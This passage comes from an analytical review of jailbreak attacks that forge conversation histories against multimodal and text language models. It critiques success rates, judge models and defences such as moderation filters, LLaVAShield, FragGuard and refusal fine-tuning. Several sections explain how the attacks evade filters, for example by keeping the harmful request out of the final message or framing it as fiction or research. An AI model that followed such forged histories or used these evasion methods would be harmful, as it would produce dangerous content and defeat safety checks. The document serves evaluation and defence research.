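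Chen and colleagues reran VisCo on GPT-4o with different requests and a single user turn, and its success rate was only 26%. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on the details of the test.

### What the invented dialogue contributes

Miao and colleagues also ran an ablation on GPT-4o, using the same 50 requests with one try each. The table shows the results, with the number of successes calculated from the percentages.

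| Version of the attack | Successes out of 50 | Success rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, three invented rounds | 25 | 50% | 3.72 |
| No invented dialogue | 18 | 36% | 3.34 |
| No rewording of the final request | 21 | 42% | 3.68 |
| Two invented rounds | 21 | 42% | 3.84 |
| Four invented rounds | 27 | 54% | 3.98 |

The forged history made a difference of seven requests. To see how much a result like this could vary by chance, one can treat the 50 requests as a random sample of similar ones and compute a 95% confidence interval for each rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

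$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $n = 50$, an observed rate of 50% has an interval of about 37% to 63%, and a rate of 36% has an interval of about 24% to 50%. The intervals overlap because each rate is uncertain by about 13 points either way and the two rates are only 14 points apart.

Two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap. The interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favor of no dialogue to 33 points in favor of the dialogue. Since both versions used the same requests, a more sensitive test would count only the requests whose outcome changed. If the dialogue turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it turned nine failures into successes and two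 successes into failures, the net gain would still be seven, but the figure would be about 7%. Miao and colleagues report only totals, so a reader can't tell how many outcomes changed in each direction.

A larger sample would have helped, and MM-SafetyBench contains 1,680 requests. With about 200 requests per version, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 14 points, even without matching the requests across versions.

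Even with a larger sample, the comparison would be flawed, because VisCo's final requests refer back to the invented dialogue and make less sense without it. If a user asks for "more detail on the second option" in an otherwise empty conversation, the model may ask which option the user means or guess wrong. Neither answer would score 5, even though the model hasn't refused. The run without the forged history may also have lacked the pictures. Both problems would make the forged history look more influential than it is.

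The average scores suggest that many failures weren't refusals. Answers that scored below 5 averaged about 2.4, both with and without the dialogue, whereas a plain refusal should score 1. A better control would keep a dialogue about the same picture but replace the harmful content with innocent content. The final request could still refer to the earlier turns, and the experiment would measure what the harmful content adds.

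Even with these problems, GPT-4o gave a top-scoring harmful answer to 36% of the final requests when no forged history preceded them. FigStep got such answers to only 12% of the same 50 requests. The wording of the final request therefore seems to account for much of the attack's success, as it did in Response Attack.

The results for different numbers of rounds are even less certain. Success rose from 42% with two rounds to 50% with three and 54% with four, and Miao and colleagues infer that longer dialogues make the deception more coherent. But the attack succeeded on only six more requests with four rounds than with two. The average harm score was also higher with two rounds than with three, which doesn't fit a steady improvement.

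### Five tries instead of one

If every try succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At the measured one-try success rate of 50%, five tries should succeed on $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, of requests. VisCo's best-of-five result on the same 50 requests was 76%. Chance in the one-try result can't easily explain the gap. Even if the true one-try rate were 37%, the bottom of its interval, the expected five-try rate would be about 90%, above the 86% at the top of the interval around the observed 76%.

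The likely reason is that some requests fail repeatedly. For example, if about a quarter of the requests never succeeded and the rest succeeded on 65% of tries, the success rate would be roughly 50% with one try and 76% with five. The difficulty of real requests probably varies more gradually, but any large variation has this effect, because extra tries mostly help with requests that sometimes work.

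This also limits what a best-of-five figure reveals about a single try. If the tries for each request are independent and equally likely to succeed, the average one-try rate $\bar p$ must satisfy

$$1 - (1-A_5)^{1/5} \le \bar p \le A_5$$

where $A_5$ is the best-of-five rate. The lower limit applies when all requests are equally hard, and the upper limit when each request either always works or never does. For the 85.0% on GPT-4o, the one-try rate could therefore be anywhere from about 32% to 85%. If the baseline had only one try, VisCo's lead with one try could be as small as 10 points or as large as 63. The ablation suggests something in between, although it used different requests.

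Repeating a request after a refusal differs from trying a new forged history, which contains no refusals. In text-only tests on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues found that direct requests succeeded 12% of the time. Repeating the request with minor changes after each refusal raised this to 18%, while a conversation that gradually built up to the request succeeded 71% of the time. On the other three models, repetition added only two to four percentage points. When requests were repeated, the real refusals earlier in the conversation may have primed the model to refuse again.

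Some requests still fail after many more tries. On gpt-oss-120B, the search in ContextualJailbreak (Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues) obtained a seriously harmful answer to 40% of requests within 10 tries, 74% within 50 and 90% within its limit of 100. If each round of 10 tries had an independent 40% chance of success on every request, ten rounds would have reached more than 99%, even without learning from failures as this search did. On Qwen3-8B, the search succeeded on every request within 10 tries, so a limit on tries would have protected the larger model much more than the smaller one.

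The right number of attempts to allow when measuring success depends on the attacker. Someone with API access and a program that writes new dialogues can make many attempts, so a best-of-five or even best-of-100 rate is realistic. Such rates are much less realistic for a person typing into a chat site that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. Reporting success at several attempt limits is more useful than reporting a single rate because it also shows how quickly the attack succeeds.

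### Genuine multi-turn attacks on multimodal models

Success rates for genuine multi-turn attacks indicate how much an attacker can achieve without forging anything. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* reports that a fixed three-turn attack on MM-SafetyBench succeeded 77.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. VisCo's rates were eight or nine points higher, but it had up to five tries, while the three-turn attack apparently had one. However, VisCo needed a score of 5 to count as a success, while the three-turn attack needed only a 4 from either of two judge models.

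The eight-point gap between VisCo and the three-turn attack probably means little, because the two studies differ by more than that on nominally the same baseline. Both tested the benchmark's own attack on GPT-4o. Miao and colleagues measured a success rate of 22.2%, while the other researchers, using their own adaptation of the attack, measured 12.3%.

*Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called MAPA that adapts to the target's replies. It succeeded on 88.3% of requests to GPT-4o mini and on 92% to 100% of 60 HarmBench requests to three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. MAPA makes up to three attempts at each request and tries several versions of each message.

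It can also go back and replace an earlier turn. The target wrote every reply in the final conversation, but the attacker chose which ones to keep. Authentication wouldn't stop this unless the service also kept users from returning to earlier turns.

Because MAPA sends so many messages, Choi and colleagues reran the competing attacks with roughly the same number of queries per request, about 16 to 35. ActorAttack's average success rate rose from 27% to 62%. The strongest competitor, Chain of Attack, rose from 71% to 85%, which cut MAPA's lead from 26 points to 12, so much of the original lead came from giving MAPA more queries. Miao and colleagues report no similar test for VisCo's baseline.

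*MIRAGE* (You, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) reports lower rates for an attack that tells a story through a series of pictures. Across two sets of requests, the attack succeeded 43% to 45% of the time on GPT-4V, 64% to 66% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 43% to 53% on four other models. Sending everything in one turn lowered the rate by 11 to 17 percentage points on three open models, so using several turns seems to have helped.

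| Attack | Target | What counted as success | Tries per request | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCo (forged) | GPT-4o | A score of 5 from one judge model | Up to 5 | 85.0% |
| VisCo (forged), 50 requests | GPT-4o | A score of 5 from one judge model | 1 | 50% |
| Three-turn attack (genuine) | GPT-4o | A score of 4 or 5 from either of two judge models | Apparently 1 | 77.3% |
| MAPA (genuine) | GPT-4o mini | A classifier trained to detect harmful answers | Up to 3, with several versions of each message | 88.3% |
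| MIRAGE (genuine) | GPT-4V | A toxicity tool, then human review | Apparently 1 | 43–45% |

The table shows that attackers can reach high success rates on models from this period without forging anything. It doesn't show whether a forged history works better than a genuine conversation, because the target models, requests, judges and budgets differ. A fair test would run a genuine attack, then rerun it with the target's replies replaced by invented ones and the user's messages unchanged.

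MIRAGE and MAPA also conflict on what pictures add. When MIRAGE replaced its pictures with text descriptions, the attack's success rate fell by 7 to 16 percentage points on the three open models. VisCo lacks this kind of text-only comparison, though MIRAGE's test did not use forged replies. But when MAPA added generated pictures to Chain of Attack, the average success rate fell from 71% to 57%. Most of that drop came from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, where the rate fell from 63% to 32%. The paper concludes that obviously harmful pictures make this model more cautious.

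MAPA avoids the problem by choosing at each turn whether to use a picture. In a smaller test, it averaged 88.9%, compared with 82.2% for a text-only version, a difference of two requests out of 30 on each model. The full version also sent three candidate messages per turn instead of one, so the extra candidates, rather than the pictures, could explain the improvement.

### How the judge affects the rate

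Researchers usually rely on a judge model to score the hundreds or thousands of answers. Changing the judge can considerably change the result for the same answers. In the three-turn study, the researchers replaced one of their two judges, GPT-4, with the smaller Mistral-7B. The success rate fell from 77.3% to 67.5% on GPT-4o and from 82.3% to 68.1% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a small LLaVA model, it barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.4%.

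The choice of judge can also favor one attack over another. Choi and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4o mini with two judges: a version of Llama 2 trained to classify harmful answers, and GPT-4o mini itself. Switching from the Llama 2 judge to GPT-4o mini raised MAPA's success rate by 5 points, from 88.3% to 93.3%, but raised its three rivals' rates by 18 to 20 points. MAPA's lead over the strongest rival shrank from 35 points to 20, though neither judge is necessarily right.

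A judge that wrongly marks answers as harmful inflates the success rate more when the attacker gets several tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly gives 5% of its answers the top score. The model would appear to fail on 5% of requests with one try each, and on $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, with five tries, if the errors are independent. In practice a judge may repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so the effect would usually be smaller. A judge can also miss harmful answers, and further tries make up for some of those misses.

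People can check a judge model's scoring by hand, but a small sample gives limited reassurance. In the three-turn study, the researchers read 65 answers from GPT-4o and counted 45 successes, while their judge models had counted 48. For the small LLaVA model, the counts were 58 and 57. These totals are close, but readers can't tell from them how often the people and the judges disagreed about individual answers. For GPT-4o, the judges might have wrongly counted three answers as successes and made no other mistakes, or wrongly counted ten and missed seven.

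MIRAGE used a different method to judge answers, and it probably missed some harmful ones. Google's Perspective API first scored each answer for toxic language, and people then reviewed only the answers it flagged. This let them remove false alarms but not catch harmful answers the tool had missed. Instructions for a crime can be calm and polite, so a tool built to detect toxic language might not flag them. This could be one reason why MIRAGE's rates are lower than the others.

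VisCo's judge had to assess both how dangerous an answer was and how well it matched the original harmful request, which is harder when the invented conversation is about something like writing a novel. One sample answer that received the top score of 5 describes crime fiction scenes set in an ordinary living room. It seems less useful to a real criminal than that score implies, at least in the shortened form that Miao and colleagues print. GPT-4o was also one of the targets as well as the judge, and a model may score its own style of writing differently from that of others.

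Their appendix also reports an average harm score of 0.86 for the baseline on one category of requests, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. Presumably the average counts some missing answers as zeros. This has little effect on the overall rates, but it is a good reason to check how a study handles errors and empty replies.

### Requests for advice

The success rate also depends on which requests a benchmark includes. MM-SafetyBench has 13 categories of request, based on scenarios that OpenAI prohibited. They include fraud and malware, but four concern legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions. Judging from the percentages for each category, these four contain 555 of the 1,680 requests, about a third.

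A model can often answer such questions without causing harm. Asked about retirement savings, for example, it might sensibly explain the main options and suggest talking to an adviser. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how strictly the judge applies the old policy. A more confident reply may score higher even if it is accurate.

The baseline's scores on GPT-4o suggest that these categories measure something different from the others. For requests about illegal activity, its answers averaged 1.02 on the five-point scale, so GPT-4o almost always gave a harmless reply. For health advice they averaged 3.15, although only 14.7% scored 5. GPT-4o was evidently already answering many of the health questions, but its answers usually fell short of what the judge scored as a 5. VisCo raised the success rate to 89.7% for illegal activity and 80.7% for health advice. The increase for illegal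 activity required GPT-4o to stop refusing, but much of the increase for health advice could have come from longer or less cautious answers.

Easy requests don't inflate VisCo's overall rate. Leaving out political lobbying, where the baseline already succeeded 64.7% of the time, and the four advice categories removes 708 requests. On the remaining 972, VisCo's rate on GPT-4o is 85.3%, almost the same as before. The baseline's rate falls from 22.2% to 13.4%, so VisCo's lead grows. VisCo also succeeded on 88.2% of 110 requests with pictures from HarmBench, which has no separate category for legal, financial or health advice.

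The success rate of the weaker attack, the baseline, depends much more on the mix of requests. Political lobbying, financial advice and economic harm account for 237 of its 373 successes. A single overall rate can therefore make a weak attack look moderately successful even if it almost never works on the requests that matter most.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, so the attack success rates against them are a poor guide to current systems. ContextualJailbreak, published in May 2026, has newer evidence from text-only conversations. The table breaks down the results for the 40 attacks that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues transferred from gpt-oss-120B to commercial models. A score of 0 means a refusal or safe answer, 4 means nearly complete instructions, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

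| Target model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 40 (90.0%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 (70.0%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 (70.0%) | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 2 | 25 |

Even with so few attacks, the gap between the companies is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval is about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5 has only 39 scores in total, but one missing answer wouldn't change that conclusion. The two Claude models are too close to rank.

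If only a score of 5 counted as a success, as in VisCo's evaluation, GPT-5's rate would fall from 70.0% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.5% to 7.5%. The higher figures are still concerning, because someone with relevant skills could fill in what a response scoring 4 leaves out. But comparing GPT-5's 70.0% directly with VisCo's 85.0% for GPT-4o would overstate how vulnerable GPT-5 is by comparison.

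These rates cover only attacks that had already worked on gpt-oss-120B, so they leave out the requests on which the search never reached the top score. The search produced top-scoring answers to 36 of its 50 requests, or 37 by another count in the paper. Some requests therefore probably appear more than once among the 40 attacks, which makes the results less independent than those from 40 different requests.

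The judge was gpt-oss-120B as well. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used its scores to guide the search, choose which attacks to keep and measure their success on the commercial models. The search may therefore have favored conversations that produce answers this judge overrates. The same judge scored every target's answers, so comparisons between targets are more reliable than the rates themselves. The researchers leave checks by people and other judges to future work.

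A model can have a low transfer rate and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it. When the researchers moved attacks between their four open models, success depended strongly on which model the attack was found on. Attacks found on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded only 8% of the time on gpt-oss-20B, while those found on gpt-oss-120B succeeded 72% of the time. When the search targeted gpt-oss-20B directly, it eventually obtained a seriously harmful answer to every request.

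The results for the Claude models could be misleading in the same way, because nobody adapted these attacks to them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues mention another attack, Jargon, that reportedly reached a success rate of at least 90% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when its creators optimized it for each model. The low rates for Claude are good evidence that these conversations transfer poorly to it. Measuring how well Claude resists forged histories in general would require a search for attacks that work on Claude. That search would need to include pictures to support conclusions about multimodal attacks.

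## Training and filtering against forged histories

Outsiders can't easily tell whether attacks have low success rates against Claude because of its training or because of filters around it, but they can test defences that anyone can install. Miao and colleagues tried five of these against Response Attack and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to resist it. The table gives the attack's success rate with up to three forged dialogues per request.

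| Defence | Llama-3-8B, outline | Llama-3-8B, full reply | GPT-4o, outline | GPT-4o, full reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 76.0% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Rephrasing the input | 73.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Protective suffix | 56.0% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 50.5% | 52.0% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
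| Fine-tuning | 2.0% | 8.5% | not tested | not tested |

Meng and colleagues ran a similar test of Dialogue Injection on Gemma-2-9B, but instead reported a pass rate, which is the share of already successful attack prompts that still get past a defence.

| Defence | Forged agreement | Preliminary task |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% |
| Protective system prompt | 100% | 79.8% |
| Protective suffix | 98.5% | 87.1% |
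| OpenAI's moderation service | 100% | 72.5% |
| Second model that reviews the input | 65.1% | 69.0% |
| Average | 93% | 82% |

A pass rate excludes requests on which the attack failed even without a defence. With one query, the preliminary-task version succeeded on 28.7% of AdvBench requests to this model, so a 69.0% pass rate would reduce that to about 20%. The averages also include the perplexity filter, which stopped none of the older attacks in the same test either. The best older attack had an average pass rate of 71%, so the preliminary-task version was only moderately better at getting past these defences.

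### Defences built for odd text

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks any input whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. It works well against attacks that append gibberish found by automated search, because such gibberish has very high perplexity.

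A forged history contains no gibberish. In Response Attack, a language model writes the whole dialogue, so the text is predictable. The filter didn't change any of the four success rates. A stricter limit probably wouldn't help, since it would block a hurried customer's misspelled message before it blocked a polished forgery.

Rephrasing fails for a related reason. Another model rewrites the input in different words with the same meaning, which destroys a gibberish string or a trick that depends on exact spelling. But the rewritten version of the forged conversation about tomatoes still explains how to grow them in pots. Rephrasing lowered the success rate of Response Attack by 2 to 9.5 percentage points.

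Protective prompts add an instruction, either in the system message or after the user's text, to put safety first rather than trying to detect attacks. Miao and colleagues used RPO, a suffix optimized for this purpose. It lowered the success rate of the outline version on Llama-3-8B by 20 percentage points, but the other three rates by only 1.5 to 5 points.

The same suffix worked much better against ActorAttack, a real multi-turn attack, cutting its success rate on GPT-4o from 84.5% to 50.0%. One possible reason is that in a real conversation the suffix can influence every reply the model writes, so the attacker has to get past it several times, whereas in a forged conversation the model writes only the last reply. Miao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

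Dialogue Injection can also get around a protective system prompt by supplying a replacement. Gemma 2's template has no system role, so the attacker's replacement goes into the user's text, and the protective instruction presumably does too. If so, neither is labeled as more authoritative. A model with a real system role might have followed the protective instruction more often, provided the service didn't let clients write to that role.

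These defences also affect honest users, though neither study measured how much. For instance, rephrasing would spoil a request to proofread a sentence, because the model would receive an altered version. A protective prompt could make a model refuse borderline but legitimate questions.

### The last message or the whole conversation

Moderation services and safety classifiers screen for harmful meaning, so they can catch harmful text even when it is fluent. They did better than the other add-on defences in the Response Attack test, but the attack still succeeded on about half the requests.

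Miao and colleagues gave OpenAI's moderation service only the final user message, which they describe as its typical use. They gave Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, the whole dialogue. Attack success rates were only 3.5 to 9.5 points lower with Llama Guard, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra context because the two classifiers differ in other ways. The researchers also joined the messages with line breaks and no role labels, which may have made it harder for Llama Guard to distinguish questions from answers.

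One proposed explanation is that both classifiers helped because the forged reply often contains some unsafe material that a filter can flag. That can't explain the result for the moderation service, which never received the forged reply. A better explanation is that the follow-up question revealed the topic. Response Attack uses the original request when writing its follow-ups, to keep the conversation on topic, so some of the harmful intent remains in the final message.

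An attacker can keep the harmful request out of the final message. The Context Compliance Attack ends with the user simply accepting, and a filter can't judge that message without knowing what the user accepted. The forged-agreement version of Dialogue Injection ends with a request to improve the assistant's last answer, and all of its successful prompts passed OpenAI's moderation service. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the final message. Their explanation makes most sense if the service checked only that message, since the harmful request still appears in plain words in the history.

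Checking the whole conversation closes this gap, but mildly worded attacks can still get through. The auxiliary model in Response Attack rewrites the request as research, fiction or safety work, and the forged reply keeps the same tone. Real novelists and safety engineers write this way too, so a classifier that flags every such conversation will block them, while one that allows these conversations will let the attack through. The target model also has to distinguish these legitimate requests from attacks.

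Retries also help the attacker. Consider the full-reply version on GPT-4o, which succeeded on 48% of requests with Llama Guard in place and up to three dialogues each. If the dialogues for a given request are independent and equally likely to succeed, the bounds from the last section put the success rate of a single dialogue between

$$1 - (1 - 0.48)^{1/3} \approx 20\% \quad \text{and} \quad 48\%$$

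Without a filter, a single dialogue succeeded 79.0% of the time. Llama Guard may therefore have stopped most individual attempts, even though about half the requests eventually got through. A service that suspended users after repeated flags would stop more attacks with the same classifier.

### Conversations with pictures

Filters that check text and pictures separately can miss a meaning that depends on both, as in the houseplant example. *LLaVAShield* describes a moderation model of the same name that takes as input the whole conversation, with each picture where it appeared, and a list of policies to enforce. It rates the user's side and the assistant's side separately, lists any policies each side broke, and gives an explanation.

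The separate ratings could help against forgeries. If the assistant's side of a history is unsafe, either someone invented it or the model has already failed, and a service has reason to stop in both cases. However, the moderator learned from conversations in which the assistant's replies were real. The researchers ran an automated search for multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and found 756 unsafe dialogues. They combined these with 2,000 ordinary dialogues from an existing dataset and many altered copies. In some copies, GPT-5-mini rewrote the assistant's unsafe replies as acceptable ones, so that the moderator would learn not to blame an assistant for what the user had asked.

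They tested it on 330 dialogues. The last column of the table follows from the percentages in the paper.

| Moderator | Unsafe user sides caught | Unsafe assistant sides caught | Safe assistant sides wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 87.6% | 3 of 201 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 64.3% | 1 of 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 48.8% | 0 of 201 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | not tested | 23.3% | 8 of 201 |
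| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6% | 17.1% | 5 of 201 |

Llama Guard 4 accepts multiple images and turns, yet it missed more than 90% of hostile users. The labels probably account for part of the gap. The researchers marked every user in an unsafe dialogue as unsafe because they knew the user was an attacker. Some of these conversations begin innocently and escalate slowly, so another moderator might judge the user's side acceptable under its own rules. OpenAI's service was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only one image per call.

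LLaVAShield also had an advantage because its training and test dialogues came from the same collection. The unsafe dialogues in that collection came from one attack program and the ordinary ones from a different dataset, so a model could score well on the test by learning how the two sources differ in style.

LLaVAShield's results on another benchmark, VLGuard, which pairs pictures with questions and includes both safe and unsafe pairs, give some support to this worry. LLaVAShield caught 98.7% of the unsafe pairs, far more than GPT-5-mini's 76.8%, but its precision was only 83.6%, so about one in six of its alarms was false. The published percentages fit a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 558 safe inputs. On that basis, LLaVAShield wrongly flagged 193 of the safe inputs, or 35%, while GPT-5-mini flagged 10 and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2. The paper presents this benchmark as evidence that its model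 generalizes well. The results support that claim for catching unsafe inputs, but a service that refused a third of harmless picture questions would soon lose users.

LLaVAShield also flagged 97.6% of inputs from MM-SafetyBench, about twice the rate of any other moderator in the comparison. That benchmark has no safe inputs, so a moderator that flagged everything would score 100%. LLaVAShield must have flagged most of the benchmark's many requests for ordinary advice.

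In the paper's one reported test of false alarms, the researchers took 50 unsafe dialogues, removed the policies that each one broke from the moderator's list, and checked whether the moderator would now let them through. LLaVAShield let all 50 through, while GPT-5-mini still flagged 30% of the user sides and 34% of the assistant sides. This shows that LLaVAShield follows the list it receives, which is useful for a company with unusual rules. However, its training data included examples of this kind, and the test provides little evidence about how it handles harmless conversations.

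Even a low false-alarm rate can be expensive, because most conversations aren't attacks. Let $a$ be the share of conversations that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks that a moderator catches, and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\,a}{r\,a + f\,(1-a)}$$

Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 conversations are attacks. At the assistant-side rates from its own test, $r = 87.6\%$ and $f = 1.5\%$, LLaVAShield would catch 88 of the attacks and flag about 1,490 harmless conversations. Only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 97% in the test, where unsafe replies were far more common. The false-alarm rate for innocent users might be lower than 1.5%, because at least 41 of the 201 safe assistant sides in the test belonged to conversations with a hostile user. With so many false alarms, a closer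 check would be a more sensible response to a flag than an automatic refusal.

### Checking the answer

An output filter checks what the model wrote, so it doesn't have to infer what the user intended. If the filter receives only that text, the forged history can't influence it directly.

The results for Llama Guard 3 suggest that answers are easier to classify than forged histories. When it was used as an input filter, the full-reply version of Response Attack still had a 48% success rate on GPT-4o. Miao and colleagues also used it as an alternative judge of the undefended model's answers, and it found at least one harmful answer for 97.5% of requests. The difference is large, although an output filter would have a somewhat harder task than the judge, because it has to catch every harmful answer the attacker draws, and a judge usually gets the original request to compare with the answer.

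Meng and colleagues did not test output filters because chat services display each word as the model produces it, and a filter that needs the complete reply would make users wait. Some services may accept that delay.

*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* proposes an output filter called FragGuard. It cuts the reply into fragments of fixed length and has three language models score each fragment for toxicity. If any score exceeds a threshold, the user receives a standard refusal in place of the whole reply. The filter scores fragments separately because a few harmful sentences can escape notice in a long, otherwise innocent answer.

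FragGuard reduced the success rate of the paper's own three-turn attack from 91.5% to 1.0% on a small LLaVA model and from 77.3% to 8.1% on GPT-4o. Most of the reduction came from checking the reply at all, since the rates fell to 4.4% and 13.5% when the same three models scored the reply as a whole.

The researchers then replaced one of the three models, OpenAI's o1, with the much smaller Mistral-7B and tested more targets. Scoring fragments now made a bigger difference. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time when the filter scored whole replies and 0.6% when it scored fragments. However, Mistral-7B was also one of the two judges in this test. This overlap makes the filter look more effective, because the filter had already removed many of the answers that Mistral-7B would have marked as harmful.

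FragGuard checks only text, so it would miss a forbidden drawing of the shop's mascot. It can also miss text that is harmful only in context. For example, if a user asks which of two pills is dangerous with alcohol, a filter can't judge whether the reply "the white one" is harmful from those words alone. A discount code is simpler to protect because the shop knows the code and its software can search each reply for it, although a model could still spell it out letter by letter.

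The cost to honest users is almost unknown. The researchers tried one harmless picture with one question, found that FragGuard left the answer alone, and inferred that it doesn't reduce usefulness. There is reason to expect more trouble with long answers, since a single high score is enough to block everything. If each model wrongly flags a harmless fragment with probability $f$, independently of the rest, the chance of losing a harmless reply with $N$ fragments is

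$$1 - (1-f)^{3N}$$

With $f = 0.5\%$ and ten fragments, that is about 14%, compared with 1.5% for one check of the whole reply by each model. Errors on neighbouring fragments probably overlap, which would lower the 14% figure. Checking ten fragments also takes 30 calls to other models for one answer. A service could release each fragment as soon as it passes, which would reduce the delay that worried Meng and colleagues, but a reader would then receive the start of a harmful answer before the filter reached the part that showed it was harmful.

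### Training on conversations that have already gone wrong

Fine-tuning had by far the largest effect in the Response Attack test. Miao and colleagues reasoned that models rarely train on conversations whose history already contains harmful content and where the right response is still to refuse. Duan and Qian proposed a similar gap in training.

The researchers took 600 harmful instructions from an existing dataset and removed any overlap with their HarmBench test requests. They collected 1,000 forged dialogues that had succeeded against Llama-3-70B, half with full replies and half with outlines, and used GPT-4.1 to replace each harmful answer with a refusal. They then added 2,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful and trained Llama-3-8B on the mixture.

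During training, the model was scored only on the final refusal. Scoring it on the forged replies too would have taught it to write them.

Training on a thousand examples removed most of this model's vulnerability to Response Attack. The attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 8.5% with a full reply and from 76.0% to 2.0% with an outline, while the best filter in the same comparison left the rates at 48.0% and 47.0%. This is evidence that training can change a model's tendency to stay coherent with its history. One table in the paper's appendix swaps the full-reply and outline versions, evidently by mistake.

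The test requests were new to the model, but the same software wrote the forged dialogues for training and testing, using the same strategies for making a request sound legitimate. The model may therefore have learned to recognize the style of those dialogues. ActorAttack, which the training data didn't include, is a harder test. Its success rate fell from 78.0% to 34.5%, so the training carried over to real conversations that gradually turn harmful, though much less completely. The researchers didn't test forged histories from other attacks, such as Dialogue Injection. They also didn't let an attacker adapt to the new model, so a modified Response Attack might recover some of its success.

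The defense slightly lowered scores on two standard tests of ability. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 63.0%. Neither test measures wrongful refusals, because the questions give a model little reason to refuse.

The training data give some reason to worry about such refusals. All 1,000 conversations with a harmful history end in a refusal, and the other 2,000 conversations are ordinary. A model could fit these data by refusing whenever the history contains something harmful, whatever the user asks next. It might then refuse someone who pastes in a threatening letter and asks how to report it to the police, or someone who drops an earlier harmful topic and asks for a bread recipe.

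To check whether a model refuses too often, researchers could take the forged dialogues from the test and change only the final request to a harmless one. A well-trained model should refuse the original request and answer the new one. Researchers could also add such conversations to the training data, which would teach the model to look closely at a request that follows a harmful turn, but not to decide its answer from that turn alone.

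Only someone who can change the model's weights can use this remedy, so a shop that rents a commercial model has to rely on its provider. The remedy is also untested against forged histories in multimodal models. Miao and colleagues and Meng and colleagues used only text, while LLaVAShield and FragGuard dealt with pictures, but in conversations where the target model had really written the replies. The training method would work with pictures in the history, but the examples would have to include pictures that the forged turns misdescribe, because a model trained only on text might recognize a harmful reply and still accept a false claim about a blurred brown shape.
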